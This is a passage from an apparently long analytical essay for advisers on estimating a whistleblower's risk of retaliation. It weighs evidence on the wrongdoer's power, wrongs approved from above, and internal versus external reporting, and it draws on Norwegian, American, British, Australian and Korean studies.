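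Reporting rates give little support to another explanation, that where speaking up is the norm, a report is an ordinary event that nobody needs to avenge. About half of Norwegian witnesses report, but so did half of American federal witnesses in 1992, when 37% of the identified reporters perceived a reprisal or threat. The Norwegian reporting rate also hardly changed between 2010 and 2016, while sanctions nearly doubled.

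A narrower version of the argument is that many Norwegian reports come from managers and union representatives who report as part of their role, and that these routine cases lower the average rate of retaliation. If so, a survey that excludes them should find more retaliation. Bjørkelo and colleagues excluded them and found sanctions in only 7% of cases, the lowest rate of any Norwegian survey. This result doesn't support the argument, but the test is imperfect because their definition also excluded people who reported wrongs against themselves, and these people may fare worse than most.

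The estimated rate of retaliation starts lower for a Norwegian client than for an American one, and rises in the same way if the accused is a manager.

### How silence distorts the figures

The wrongdoer's power also affects whether people report at all. Batolas and colleagues combined 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants, on people's willingness to report a wrongdoer. Participants were more willing when the wrongdoer was near their own level, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34). If one participant judged a near-equal and another judged a superior, the first would be more willing to report about 60% of the time. Participants were less willing to report friends (*d* = −0.46), and since people tend to make friends at their own level, the two effects can cancel out.

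These experiments measured intentions, so they show that power deters people from reporting, but not what happens to those who report. Deterrence can also hide how much a powerful wrongdoer raises the risk of retaliation. Suppose 200 people witness wrongdoing by someone with little power and another 200 witness the same wrongdoing by someone powerful. In each group, half are vulnerable to retaliation, perhaps because they are on short contracts, and half are well protected. The powerful wrongdoer doubles everyone's risk of retaliation, which scares most of the vulnerable witnesses into silence.

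| | Weak wrongdoer | Powerful wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed witnesses who report | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Exposed reporters who suffer retaliation | 15 (30%) | 6 (60%) |
| Protected witnesses who report | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Protected reporters who suffer retaliation | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Rate that a survey of reporters finds | 20 of 100 (20%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Rate if half of each group had reported | 20% | 40% |

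In this example, power doubles every person's risk of retaliation, but the survey shows a difference of only seven percentage points. If none of the exposed witnesses reported a powerful wrongdoer, the survey would show 20% in both columns, and power would seem not to matter. Counting victims among all witnesses reverses the difference, because 16 of the 200 who saw a powerful wrongdoer suffered retaliation, compared with 20 of the 200 who saw a weak one.

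Unreported wrongdoing can also make the wrongdoer's power appear to matter more than it does. If people report a powerful wrongdoer only when the wrong is grave, and grave wrongs provoke more retaliation whoever commits them, survey results will overstate the effect of power because some of the retaliation was due to the gravity of the wrong. It is hard to know whether a given study overstates or understates the effect. Researchers can reduce the error by comparing reporters with similar jobs and similar wrongs to report, but they cannot observe how much retaliation would have followed if the unreported cases had been reported.

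A fair comparison for a client deciding whether to report is between the risk of reporting and the risk of silence. Farris and colleagues came closer than most to making this comparison because they questioned victims who had told no one as well as those who had reported. Forty percent had told no one, and 21% of these women still perceived some retaliation, possibly from the offender or the offender's friends. Among women who made an official report or told someone with a duty to report, the figure was 54%. Harm to silent victims isn't retaliation for a report, but it matters to the client's decision because someone who already has a powerful enemy at work may not be safe even if she keeps quiet.

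### Rating the wrongdoer

| Source of power | Lower risk | Higher risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Same level as the reporter, or below | Above the reporter | Fairly good: Caillier; Farris and colleagues |
| Control over the job | No say over the reporter's work | Writes appraisals or assigns work | Fairly good for career harm: Farris and colleagues |
| Value to the organization | Easy to replace | Brings in money or rare skills | Mostly theory |
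| Control over the investigation | Outsider investigates | Accused or an ally chooses the investigator | Mostly theory |

The published starting rate already includes many reports about powerful people, so accusing a manager should raise it less than one might expect. Suppose that half of the federal reporters in 2010 accused someone above them, and that the odds ratio of 1.7 from the military study applies to them. The overall rate of 36% would then split into about 42% for those who accused a superior and 30% for those who accused anyone else. In the Norwegian survey of 2018, nearly seven in ten said that a manager was responsible for the wrong. With that mix, the split would be about 40% and 28%. The contracts officer's risk would be around 30% if the colleague is her equal and a little over 40% if he is her branch chief. The ratio comes from a very different kind of case, so an adviser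 should tell a client that these figures are rough.

Multiplying the ratios for rank and chain of command would be a mistake, because Farris and colleagues tested each in a separate model and most people in a reporter's chain of command outrank her. Similarly, when a chief executive breaks the law, the wrong has approval from the top almost by definition, so an adviser who raises the estimate for the executive's rank should not raise it again in full for the approval.

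The most serious mistake is to assess only the accused person's power and overlook whoever will decide on the reprisal. Sumanth and colleagues say retaliation is usually explained by a difference in power between the whistleblower and the retaliator, who need not be the wrongdoer. A storeman who steals has little power, but his brother-in-law may run the site. It helps to list the harms the client fears, who could impose each one, and what that person owes the accused or stands to lose from the report. If the contracts officer's colleague is her equal but the division head recommended the friend's firm, her adviser should assess the division head's power.

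## Judging whether the wrong is systemic or approved from above

If the division head recommended the friend's firm, the contracts officer may be reporting more than one colleague's favouritism. The division may routinely award work this way, or the head may have told staff to do it. The dependence theory predicts a higher risk of retaliation for her in either case. But studies of retaliation seldom separate the two possibilities, and often don't separate either from the seriousness of the wrong.

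### Serious, recurring, depended on, approved

When a company dumps toxic waste every week to save money and its board consents, the wrong is serious and recurring, the company depends on it, and its leaders have approved it. These features often go together, but each can occur without the others.

| Feature | Example without the other three | What leaders stand to lose from a report |
|---|---|---|
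| Serious | A hospital pharmacist comes to work drunk one night and dispenses a fatal dose | The hospital's reputation, though they can blame the pharmacist |
| Recurring | A clerk adds ten dollars to his mileage claim every month | Almost nothing, since stopping him saves money |
| Depended on | A clerk at a small charity backdates one signature by a day on the application for its only large grant | The grant, and perhaps the charity |
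| Approved | A director lets her deputy borrow an official car for a family wedding | The director's own standing |

Systemic wrongdoing usually happens repeatedly and the organization depends on it, but leaders need not have approved it. For example, nurses on a short-staffed ward may sign for hourly checks that they have no time to make. The ward could not run without the false signatures, but the hospital's directors never ordered them and may not know about them.

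A client's own internal report can turn an unapproved wrong into an approved one. If the directors learn of the signatures in March and leave the staffing as it is, they have knowingly allowed the practice since then. Her adviser should therefore raise the estimate if leaders hear her report and do nothing.

### Rothschild and Miethe's study

Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe make the clearest claim that systemic wrongs bring harsher punishment. In *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), they concluded that retaliation was most certain and most severe when the misconduct was systemic and significant, meaning that it was part of the regular way the organization made its profits. This description combines how serious the wrong is, how often it recurs and how much the organization depends on it. It doesn't mention approval from above, although leaders probably know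 about a practice that earns their regular profits.

Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that she had found whistleblowers to study through a support service in Maryland. In the early 1990s *Parade*, an American magazine, ran a short article about whistleblowers that gave the service's toll-free number. The service received nearly 1,000 calls, and the man who ran it shared the callers' numbers with her, which became the basis of her sample. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 silent observers.

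Among the whistleblowers, 69% of those who reported internally and 84% of those who reported externally lost their jobs. Rothschild counted forced resignations and retirements as well as dismissals. She also told Joshi that 84% of whistleblowers said they suffered severe depression or anxiety, 69% a decline in physical health, 66% a severe financial decline and 53% damage to family relations. These harms result from the whole experience, and some can occur without any reprisal.

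Rothschild's callers lost their jobs far more often than identified federal reporters, about 3% of whom said in 2010 that their agency had fired them, as one would expect of callers to a support line. The first Australian project shows how much recruitment can affect results. Besides its broad employee survey, it ran a more detailed one for volunteers who had reported wrongdoing in 15 agencies. Brown and Rodney Smith found that 66% of the volunteers described deliberate bad treatment or harm, but estimated from the employee survey that the share among all reporters was 20–25%. Even so, only 5.6% of the volunteers said their employer had sacked them, a much lower share than among Rothschild's callers, who had also chosen to take part.

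The finding about systemic misconduct compares groups of callers, however, and recruitment can distort a comparison in a different way from a rate. Suppose employers fire 400 of 1,000 people who report a systemic wrong and 100 of 1,000 who report a lapse. One in five of those fired calls the support line, whatever they reported. Among people who keep their jobs, 5% of those who reported a systemic wrong call, because it still troubles them, and 1% of those who reported a lapse do. Of the 110 callers who reported systemic wrongs, 80 (73%) lost their jobs, compared with 20 of the 29 (69%) who reported lapses, so the fourfold difference in risk almost disappears among callers.

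If the real callers behaved like these invented ones, Rothschild and Miethe's sample would have hidden much of the effect of systemic wrongdoing. There is also a bias in the other direction, because someone who has lost a job has good reason to look for a pattern behind the wrong, and may even take the dismissal as proof that senior managers had approved the practice. The study is a reason to expect more retaliation for systemic wrongs, but it gives no figure that an adviser can safely add to a starting rate.

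### Tests of dependence on the wrongdoing

Near and Miceli's hypothesis is narrower than Rothschild and Miethe's conclusion because it concerns only how much the organization depends on the wrong, not how grave the wrong is. In *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life*, Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove (2026) recall Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*, in which Dr. Stockmann discovers contamination in the public baths, his town's main source of income, and soon comes into bitter conflict with the authorities and the local bourgeoisie. The play illustrates how dependence can turn people against a whistleblower even if they had no part in the wrong.

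The most direct test was a survey of internal auditors. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a summary of the survey, reports that about 8% of 490 auditors who had reported misconduct experienced retaliation. Retaliation was more likely if stopping the wrong would have hurt the company's performance, as the hypothesis predicts. It was also more likely if the wrong had harmed the public, though public harm is closer to a measure of seriousness.

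Eight percent of 490 is only about 39 people, so the comparison rests on few cases of retaliation.

Most of the auditors' cases involved waste, embezzlement, or employees who took bribes or kickbacks. Leaders usually gain by stopping such wrongs, because the employer is the victim. Rothschild told Joshi that her most frequent cases involved environmental harm, followed by financial fraud and defective products. An employer may profit from all of these. The auditors' role and the way Rothschild found her callers probably explain most of the gap between 8% and her much higher figures, but the dependence theory also predicts a gap in that direction. An adviser can begin by asking whether the wrong costs the organization money or brings money in.

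Miceli and Near (1985) analyzed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations to find out who reports wrongdoing and to whom. Whistleblowers were more likely to report outside the organization when it seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. The study doesn't test whether dependence causes retaliation, because it used the threat to predict where people reported. But if dependence leads people to report externally, researchers who don't measure it may attribute retaliation to external reporting when dependence caused it.

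Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004) compared types of wrongdoing in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, with data from the military base survey that Rehg and colleagues later used. They found that type was significantly related to how comprehensive the retaliation was. Type was also related to the cost of the wrong and the quality of the evidence, either of which might explain the result.

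The type of wrongdoing is a crude guide to how much an organization depends on it. "Safety problems" could cover both a factory that skips inspections to meet its orders and a foreman who forgets his helmet. Some of the most relevant cases may also be missing because witnesses stayed silent. People who saw mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were more likely to report than those who saw theft, waste, safety problems or discrimination. The main reason for silence was a belief that nothing could be done, which witnesses would have good reason to think if they knew that leaders had approved the wrongdoing.

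Two null results limit what an adviser can conclude. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants that focused on financial fraud, found that the type of wrongdoing affected whether they reported it but was unrelated to the retaliation they experienced. That focus left less variety to compare, so the result is weak evidence against the dependence hypothesis, but it does count against using type to predict retaliation. In the military base survey, Rehg and colleagues found that the seriousness of the wrongdoing had no significant effect on retaliation against men.

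Researchers have measured seriousness often enough to pool its correlations with retaliation across studies, but they have studied dependence much less. The auditors' survey supports the hypothesis, and Rothschild and Miethe's conclusion agrees with it, but neither shows how much risk dependence adds when seriousness is held constant.

### Why approval should matter

There is even less direct evidence on approval. None of the studies above separates wrongs that leaders approved from equally serious wrongs they did not. The evidence on rank is only a partial substitute, because a survey that records a manager as the wrongdoer doesn't show whether the manager's superiors knew.

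Leslie and Resh (2016), in *Politics and Whistleblower Retaliation*, proposed a study that comes closer to this question. It would combine federal employee surveys with data on personnel, contracts, budgets and congressional testimony to see whether political patronage and pressure are associated with perceived retaliation. The abstract reports no results. Five years earlier, Sumanth and colleagues had noted that little research explored the conditions under which retaliation occurs.

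The main reason to raise the estimate is therefore what happens to a complaint inside an organization. For example, an engineer might tell her manager that a colleague falsifies test results. If the colleague acted alone, the manager can stop him, correct the results and thank her, but if the manager told him to do it, her complaint also accuses the manager.

King (1999), writing about organizational structure and whistleblowing, points out that an employee can still report a senior wrongdoer to other members of upper management, who could stop the wrongdoing. This works only if one of them has the authority to act and took no part in approving it. If the whole executive team approved the false results, a report would accuse everyone inside the company who could stop the practice.

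The executives then can't correct the results without exposing themselves. They can choose an investigator who will find nothing, and nobody above them is likely to overturn a reprisal. The engineer's colleagues may also take the executives' hostility as permission to shun her.

Evidence from the Australian volunteers fits parts of this account. When Brown and Smith asked those who had suffered deliberate harm who was mainly responsible, 74% named senior managers, 53% named supervisors and 31% named chief executives. About one in six named an internal ethics unit, and the same share named human resources, though a reporter might expect help from either. Only 7% of cases involved co-workers without managers. Brown and Smith suggest that co-workers may need managers' open or tacit permission before they join in.

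These figures show who retaliates, but not whether approved wrongs provoke more retaliation. Managers would probably be the most common retaliators even if every wrong were an unapproved lapse, because they write appraisals and order transfers.

Approval may sometimes restrain leaders too. If the engineer has an order signed by an executive, firing her gives her a reason to publish it and perhaps a lawsuit in which to use it. The executive may instead offer her a promotion, or wait. Leaders who did not approve a wrong can also have a motive to punish the person who reports it. Lewis and colleagues note that top management may want to hide serious wrongdoing from the public to protect the organization's reputation. Approval is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for retaliation. Its clearest effect is that fewer people inside the organization can safely take the reporter's side.

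### Telling a lapse from a policy

A client often knows what happened but not who approved it, so an adviser has to infer approval from signs. A sign is useful to the extent that it is more common when leaders approved the wrong than when they did not. Suppose an adviser thinks the wrong is equally likely to have been approved or unapproved, then finds a sign that appears in 60% of approved wrongs and 20% of unapproved ones. The odds of approval rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. These percentages are invented, and for real signs an adviser has to rely on judgement.

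A written order is the strongest sign that a practice was approved from above, but it proves approval only up to the level of the person who issued it. A supervisor's remark that "the director wants this" is much weaker evidence, because a supervisor acting alone might say the same. The absence of a written order means little, because leaders who know that a practice is illegal have good reason not to write it down.

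**Budget lines** are better evidence of recurrence and dependence than of approval. A practice with its own staff, contract or budget code has probably lasted for some time, and somebody has planned for it. But the person who signed the budget may not have understood the practice. A finance director can approve "agents' commissions" without knowing that the agents bribe officials. A budget line is stronger evidence of approval if the sum was too large for a junior manager to authorize, or if the director asked what the money was for and then approved it anyway.

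Lone wrongdoers use **cover stories** too, so the clue to approval is whom the story is meant to deceive. An embezzler lies to his own bosses. When a wrong has been approved from above, the bosses usually know the truth, and the story is meant for inspectors, customers or the public. A false explanation repeated in the same words by several departments is fairly strong evidence of coordination from above, but a false entry in one employee's records is hardly evidence of it.

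**Earlier complaints** can show both that leaders knew and how they treat people who tell them. The adviser needs to find out who received the complaint, who closed it and what happened to the person who made it. If it reached the chief executive, the practice continued and the complainant was soon out of a job, this is strong evidence of approval and a direct warning about retaliation. If a middle manager never passed it on, the leaders may not have known. An investigator may also have closed it honestly for lack of evidence. Office gossip is a poor source because people are more likely to remember complaints that ended badly.

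Signs often overlap. A falsely labeled budget line is also a cover story, for example, and an adviser who counts it as two signs when estimating the odds will be overconfident. Searching for signs is also risky, because a client who copies files she has no right to see gives her employer a lawful-looking reason to discipline her. It is safer to start with what she already knows and can lawfully obtain.

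### Changing the estimate

The US military study provides an odds ratio of 1.7 for rank. There is no comparable figure for dependence or approval, so an adviser can justify the direction of an adjustment for either factor better than its size.

If the contracts officer's colleague is her equal and acted alone, the department is the victim and gains by stopping him. Her estimate can stay at about 30%. But she might then learn that the division head recommended the friend's firm for three contracts, that a previous complaint went no further than the head's office, and that the complainant was transferred a month later. Her adviser should then treat the wrong as approved within the division.

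The figure of a little over 40% for accusing a superior already reflects part of that danger. A cautious adviser might tell her to plan for a risk of about one in two, still below the 57–67% in the famous cases, and explain that the increase is a judgement rather than a measured effect. The adviser should also check how far up the approval goes. The division head has no authority over the inspector general she plans to report to. If the head of the department had approved the contracts, she would need to know how far the inspector general could act without that person's support. In a secret state programme, the approval may come from the government itself.

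## Judging the effect of reporting outside the organization

The contracts officer plans to go to her department's inspector general, but a friend might urge her to take her evidence to a newspaper or a member of Congress instead. Several studies, including Rothschild's, found that whistleblowers who reported outside their organization fared worse than those who reported internally. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), who pooled earlier studies, also found more retaliation against those who reported outside. But the case studies that Near and Miceli cite suggest that employers may have punished many of these people before they went outside, in which case avoiding the newspaper would do little to protect her.

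### When the punishment comes first

Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing to their managers, who punish 200 of them. Half of those 200 then go to a regulator or a journalist, because they are angry or have little left to lose. Only a tenth of the other 800 do the same. The managers punish nobody after that.

| | Punished | Not punished | Share punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went outside | 100 | 80 | 56% |
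| Stayed inside | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey of these people would find a rate of punishment more than four times as high among external reporters, and a correlation of about 0.42 between external reporting and punishment, although reporting externally caused none of the punishment. Everyone in the example reported internally first, and the risk of doing so was 20%. The rate among those who never reported externally is 12% only because half of the punished people left that group.

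To find out whether reporting outside the organization adds risk, researchers would have to date each report and each reprisal. They could then compare whistleblowers who had not been punished before going outside with unpunished whistleblowers who did not go outside. Suppose 80 of 800 unpunished whistleblowers went outside, and managers later punished 30% of them and 10% of the other 720. Going outside would appear to increase the risk, but the 80 might also have had more serious wrongdoing to report. Researchers seldom have enough cases, or good enough dates, to make this comparison.

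Interviews suggest that the order in the example is common. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) reports that many of the more than 200 whistleblowers Rothschild and Miethe interviewed had become whistleblowers "almost by accident". These people told a line manager and then senior management, expecting each to put things right, and thought of outside authorities only after both attempts had failed. Managers' efforts to discredit or punish them did much to turn worried employees into determined opponents.

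External reporting can also come before retaliation. *Whistleblowing and its consequences* describes a man who reported coercive treatment of patients internally at a Norwegian health organization, then externally when it continued. Retaliation followed, and his employer dismissed him when he refused a transfer to a job with no duties. He sued and lost in several courts, even though an external investigation supported his claims. His external report may have provoked his employer, but by then he had also shown that he would not drop the matter.

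### Callers to a British advice line

The best evidence on the order of events comes from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that gave free legal advice to people worried about wrongdoing at work. Researchers from the charity and the University of Greenwich coded advisers' notes on 1,000 callers from 2009 and 2010. For each of up to four attempts to raise a concern, they recorded whom the caller told and how management responded. Of these callers, 868 had already raised their concern and the rest only intended to.

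The researchers published the results first in *Whistleblowing* (2013), by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, and then, with slightly different counts, in the article by Vandekerckhove and Phillips. The article covers 1,516 reports, of which about 81% went to someone inside the organization, 17% to someone outside it and 3% to a trade union.

External reports made up 9% of first attempts, 24% of second attempts and 36% of third attempts. Of the 93 callers whose last recorded report went to a regulator, only 18 had gone there directly. The other 75 had already told somebody else, usually a manager, so most of their employers probably knew who they were before a regulator contacted them. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think such people look for a more independent recipient each time, inside or outside the organization.

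Both versions show dismissal becoming more common with each attempt, but the size of the risk depends on who is in the denominator.

| Share of callers whose employer dismissed them | After first attempt | After second attempt | After third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, callers who described a management response | 24% of 297 | 29% of 176 | 32% of 54 |
| 2013, everyone who made that attempt | 8% of 868 | 11% of 483 | 13% of 141 |
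| 2017, callers who described a management response | 29% of 331 | 37% of 213 | 44% of 57 |
| 2017, everyone who made that attempt | 11% of 868 | 16% of 484 | 18% of 142 |

About 60% of callers described no response from management, good or bad. Anyone who had just lost their job would almost certainly tell a legal adviser, so most of these callers were probably still employed when they rang. The lower percentages are therefore the better estimate of how many had lost their jobs by then. They are minimum figures for the whole course of a case, because most callers never rang back and the charity learned the final outcome for the whistleblower in only 62 cases. As with any advice line, none of these rates would apply to an ordinary whistleblower.

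The second analysis counted more dismissals at every stage. After the first attempt, it included 34 more callers with a known response and about 25 more dismissals. The researchers do not explain the difference, and an adviser who quotes either set of figures should say which analysis it comes from.

The increase from one attempt to the next is also less informative than it looks. In the 2013 figures, it could easily be due to chance because only 54 people described a response to a third attempt. The later figures show a steeper increase, but people who report three times differ from those who stop at one. Some may have kept reporting because their employer had already dismissed them.

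Grievances show how this can happen within an organization. A grievance is a formal complaint to the employer, often about the employee's own treatment. Among callers who raised a concern this way at their second attempt and described a response, 55% reported dismissal, the highest rate for any common recipient at that stage. Vandekerckhove and Phillips explain that whistleblowers tended to file grievances when they were already suffering retaliation. The grievance may also have made matters worse.

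The type of wrongdoing can also confound the comparison, because Miceli and Near found that people report externally more often when the organization seems to depend on the wrongdoing. Among the British callers, 32% of those who thought the whole organization was corrupt said they were dismissed after first trying to report the wrongdoing, compared with 22% of those who blamed one person. The pattern is inconsistent, though, because the rate was only 12% among callers who blamed a corrupt group.

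### Do regulators protect people from dismissal?

Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich concluded that raising a concern with a regulator lowers the chance of dismissal. Among callers who described a response to their first attempt to raise a concern, 24% reported dismissal, but none of those who had gone to a regulator did. At the second attempt, the figures were 29% overall and 16% for those who went to a regulator. Four years later, Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no convincing difference in how management responded after a report to a regulator.

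The earlier conclusion came from comparing percentages. The researchers' significance tests checked only whether the answers for each variable were unevenly spread. Such tests can show that some responses are more common than others among all callers, but not that people who go to regulators get different responses.

The groups were also tiny. The 2013 report does not give their sizes, but its percentages are consistent with as few as seven people at the first attempt and 13 at the second. If regulators made no difference and each person had a 24% risk of dismissal, there would be about a 15% chance that all seven kept their jobs. With so few people, a test can easily miss a real effect, so the later result does not prove that regulators offer no protection.

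Even the percentages are not very reassuring for a client who has already reported internally. On their second attempt to raise a concern, callers who went to a regulator reported fewer dismissals than average but more formal reprisals short of dismissal, such as suspension or demotion (54%, against 39% overall). The combined rate was 70% for those who went to a regulator and 68% overall. If the pattern is real, a regulator's involvement may make managers punish less severely but no less often.

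The later tests did find one significant difference: people who went to some other external body at their third attempt experienced less dismissal and formal retaliation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips could not see why the difference would appear only then, and the simplest explanation is chance. Testing two kinds of recipient at three attempts makes six comparisons, and even if no real differences exist, at least one will look significant about a quarter of the time.

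### Early and late external reports

Dworkin and Baucus (1998) studied 33 American court cases in which employers had wrongfully fired someone for whistleblowing. Employers tended to fire internal reporters immediately and external reporters later. Many of the internal reporters had complained directly to managers who were involved in the wrongdoing, which may explain why they were fired so quickly. External reporters suffered more extensive retaliation, but they had stronger evidence and more often brought about an investigation or a change.

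Because everyone in the sample had lost a job, the study cannot show whether internal or external reporters are more likely to lose theirs. The difference in timing may also arise partly because quick firings prevent some employees from reporting outside while still employed. An employee fired the day after she complains internally never gets that chance, so those who do report outside after an internal report are the ones whose employers did not fire them at once. The finding is still a useful warning to a client who assumes that an internal report gives her time to prepare.

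American lawsuits seem to show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024) describes a study by Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, and his co-authors of retaliation cases brought over eight years under two laws that protect corporate whistleblowers. NYU's *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* reports that the employee had reported only internally in 91% of 102 cases, only to the government in 5%, and both ways in 4%.

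These figures are shares of the people who suffered retaliation, but a client needs to know what share of each kind of reporter suffers it. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite survey results in which about 90% of whistleblowing in the Australian public sector stayed inside the organization. If American employees behave similarly and every reporter faces the same risk, about 90% of retaliation cases should involve purely internal reports, which is almost exactly what Kohn found. Kohn's count still shows that reporting internally does not guarantee safety, and it supports the argument for protecting internal reporters by law.

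Rodney Smith, who had analyzed the Australian volunteers' accounts with Brown, offers a better way to think about timing in his chapter "Whistleblowers and Suffering" (2014), in the *International Handbook on Whistleblowing Research*. He too found more retaliation after external reports, but he explained early and late external reports differently. In his account, people who go outside first suffer for ignoring the "proper channels" set out in law. Those who go outside later usually do so because the internal handling of their report has already gone badly wrong, so the retaliation that follows may be a continuation of what was happening before.

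Smith's account implies that advice to a client who is about to write to a regulator should depend on whether retaliation has already begun. The choice of channel may change the outcome for a client who has told nobody. But if her managers have been punishing her for months, the letter may change little, and how they have treated her so far is the best guide to what comes next.

The British figures do not support the first half of this account. Callers who went straight to a regulator reported no dismissals or formal reprisals, but did report informal reprisals and managers who blocked their access to information or resources. The group is too small to refute Smith, and British law may explain the difference. It names regulators as proper recipients of a whistleblower's report, so an employee who goes straight to one is still using an approved channel.

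Following an approved route may therefore matter more than reporting inside the organization. Evidence from the English health service, summarised by Lewis and Vandekerckhove (2015) in *Developments in Whistleblowing Research 2015*, also supports this. Staff who followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were more likely to have their concerns investigated and to be praised for reporting them. But staff may be more likely to know the procedure, and to trust it enough to use it, when their employer welcomes reports.

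### Bullying of external reporters who stay

Dismissal figures miss much of what happens to people who report outside the organization and keep their jobs. For *External Whistleblowers' Experiences of Workplace Bullying by Superiors and Colleagues*, Park, Bjørkelo and Blenkinsopp (2018) searched major South Korean newspapers from 1992 to 2013 and traced 143 people who had reported to the media or the authorities. They excluded anyone who had quit shortly before or after reporting, and all 72 who remained answered a questionnaire about how superiors and colleagues had treated them.

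Nearly all of the 72 whistleblowers described bullying. Colleagues ignored or excluded 97% of them, typically at least once a week, and spread gossip or rumours about 93%. Superiors excessively monitored the work of 88% and hinted to 85% that they should quit. More than half reported violence or threats of it, and 38 eventually left because of what followed their disclosure. In general surveys that Park and colleagues cite, only about 10–25% of employees experience workplace bullying.

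The study shows that external reporters who become known can expect a miserable time, but it had no internal reporters for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have avoided this by reporting internally. These whistleblowers had also appeared in the news, so their cases were more prominent than most. *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* describes interviews with 42 Korean external whistleblowers, some of whom told of divorce, severe money troubles and suicidal feelings, but it also lacks a comparison with internal reporters.

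The study is more informative about who joins in the bullying. Respondents who reported frequent bullying by superiors also reported frequent bullying by colleagues, and the relationship was very strong (a standardized coefficient of 0.85, where 1 would be close to perfect agreement). Park and colleagues suggest that superiors set an example or signal that they will not step in. This agrees with Brown and Smith's idea that co-workers wait for managers' permission. However, part of the relationship may come from the method, because each respondent rated both groups.

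Colleagues bullied whistleblowers somewhat less often if they understood why the person had reported outside the organization. Support from the government or campaigning groups had no detectable effect on bullying by colleagues, perhaps because these bodies deal with the employer and have little contact with its staff. A client who intends to keep working with the same people may gain more by explaining her reasons to a few of them than by seeking outside support, unless explaining would reveal a report she wants to keep confidential.

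### Which outside recipient?

A regulator, a police officer, a legislator and a journalist are all external recipients, but they differ in what they can do for a whistleblower. A regulator may be able to inspect the employer and keep the whistleblower's name private. A journalist can do more to make the matter public but cannot order the employer to do anything. The advice-line study is one of the few to distinguish between recipients.

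In the table below, the dismissal rates come from Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich and cover only callers who described a response from management. The success rates come from Vandekerckhove and Phillips and are the share of callers who said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they trusted the investigation.

| Recipient | Dismissal after first attempt | Dismissal after second attempt | Success after first attempt | Success after second attempt |
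|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 24% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Higher management | 32% | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Internal specialist, such as an auditor or hotline | 0% | 19% | 38% | 31% |
| Grievance procedure | 0% | 55% | 8% | 13% |
| Regulator | 0% | 16% | 53% | 59% |
| Other external body | 29% | 33% | 64% | 53% |
| All recipients | 24% | 29% | 16% | 25% |

The success rates differ much more than the dismissal rates do, and the later tests did find that the recipient mattered for success. Callers thought regulators and other external bodies were several times as likely as a line manager to act. Each external group had only 14 to 32 people, and the figures record what callers believed partway through a case. But they still give a client a reason to report outside the organization that is unrelated to her own safety.

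The evidence is consistent with reporting to a regulator either moderately reducing the risk of retaliation or slightly increasing it. An adviser can say that a regulator is more likely than a manager to act on a report, and that no one has shown that going to a regulator is more dangerous.

**Police and legislators.** The British researchers put police, members of parliament and campaigning organizations into a single category. Its dismissal rates are close to the average, but this could reflect a low risk for one of these recipients and a high risk for another. A legislator's support can also fail to protect a whistleblower. Park and colleagues recount a case from Alford's book *Whistleblowers* (2001) in which a US federal employee gave evidence to a Senate committee, which had said that she must suffer no retaliation. Her bosses fired her even though they expected to lose their own jobs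 for it. Anger at a perceived betrayal explains such behavior more easily than the dependence theory does.

Only ten of the 1,514 reports in the 2013 count went to the media, too few to judge the effect of reporting to journalists. Famous cases are a poor substitute because fame is correlated with press coverage. Legal protection may also be weaker for people who go to the press. Callahan and Dworkin (1994) explain in *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why* that most early US whistleblower laws did not specify a recipient but implied that the right one was the agency responsible for the problem.

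**Foreign bodies.** The advice-line study has no category for a foreign regulator or an international organization, such as a treaty verifier. Most of what can be said about them comes from law. Richard Hyde and Ashley Savage, in a chapter of the collection edited by Lewis and Vandekerckhove, point out that a whistleblower's home country may offer no protection for a report that crosses a border. If agencies in several countries then share the information, each new recipient has less contact with the whistleblower and may take less care to protect her.

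Secrecy laws make reporting to the press or to foreign bodies even riskier. In the same collection, Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project proposes that the law protect whistleblowers whatever their audience, except when a statute specifically forbids releasing the information. In that case, he would protect only reports to the organization's leaders or to designated law enforcement or legislative offices. An employee who gave such information to a journalist or a foreign inspector would be unprotected even under his model law, and might face prosecution as well as dismissal.

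### Changing the estimate for the channel

An adviser should first ask whether the client has already reported internally and what happened next. If her managers have begun to punish her, the adviser should use that punishment as the baseline for the forecast. They may well punish her further after she reports outside the organization, but they would probably have done much of that anyway.

If a whistleblower has reported internally without reprisal, the evidence does not justify raising her estimated risk of retaliation by a fixed amount for going to a regulator. It would be reasonable to warn her that managers may become more hostile once they lose control of the matter, and may prefer suspension or discipline to dismissal while a regulator is watching.

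If a whistleblower has told nobody, her risk depends mainly on whether her employer will find out who made the report. An internal report to a line manager reveals her name to someone close to the wrongdoing. A regulator may keep her name private, but confidentiality protects her much less if she has already complained to her manager, because the manager will guess who made the report. Internal hotlines have the same problem. Of the 66 British callers whose last report went to an internal specialist, 54 had already told someone else.

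The contracts officer's inspector general works inside her department but outside the division head's control, so the closest British category is probably the internal specialist. The low dismissal rates for that category may come from as few as six people at the first attempt and 16 at the second, which is too few to justify lowering her estimate of about one in two. She can more easily act on the order in which she tells people. If she goes to the division head first, out of courtesy, he will know who is making the report before anyone independent has the evidence.

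If she goes to a newspaper instead, her adviser has no measured effect to add for that choice. The adviser should switch to the 57–67% rate from the famous cases, without increasing it because she chose a newspaper.

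## Adjusting for support, rank and legal protection

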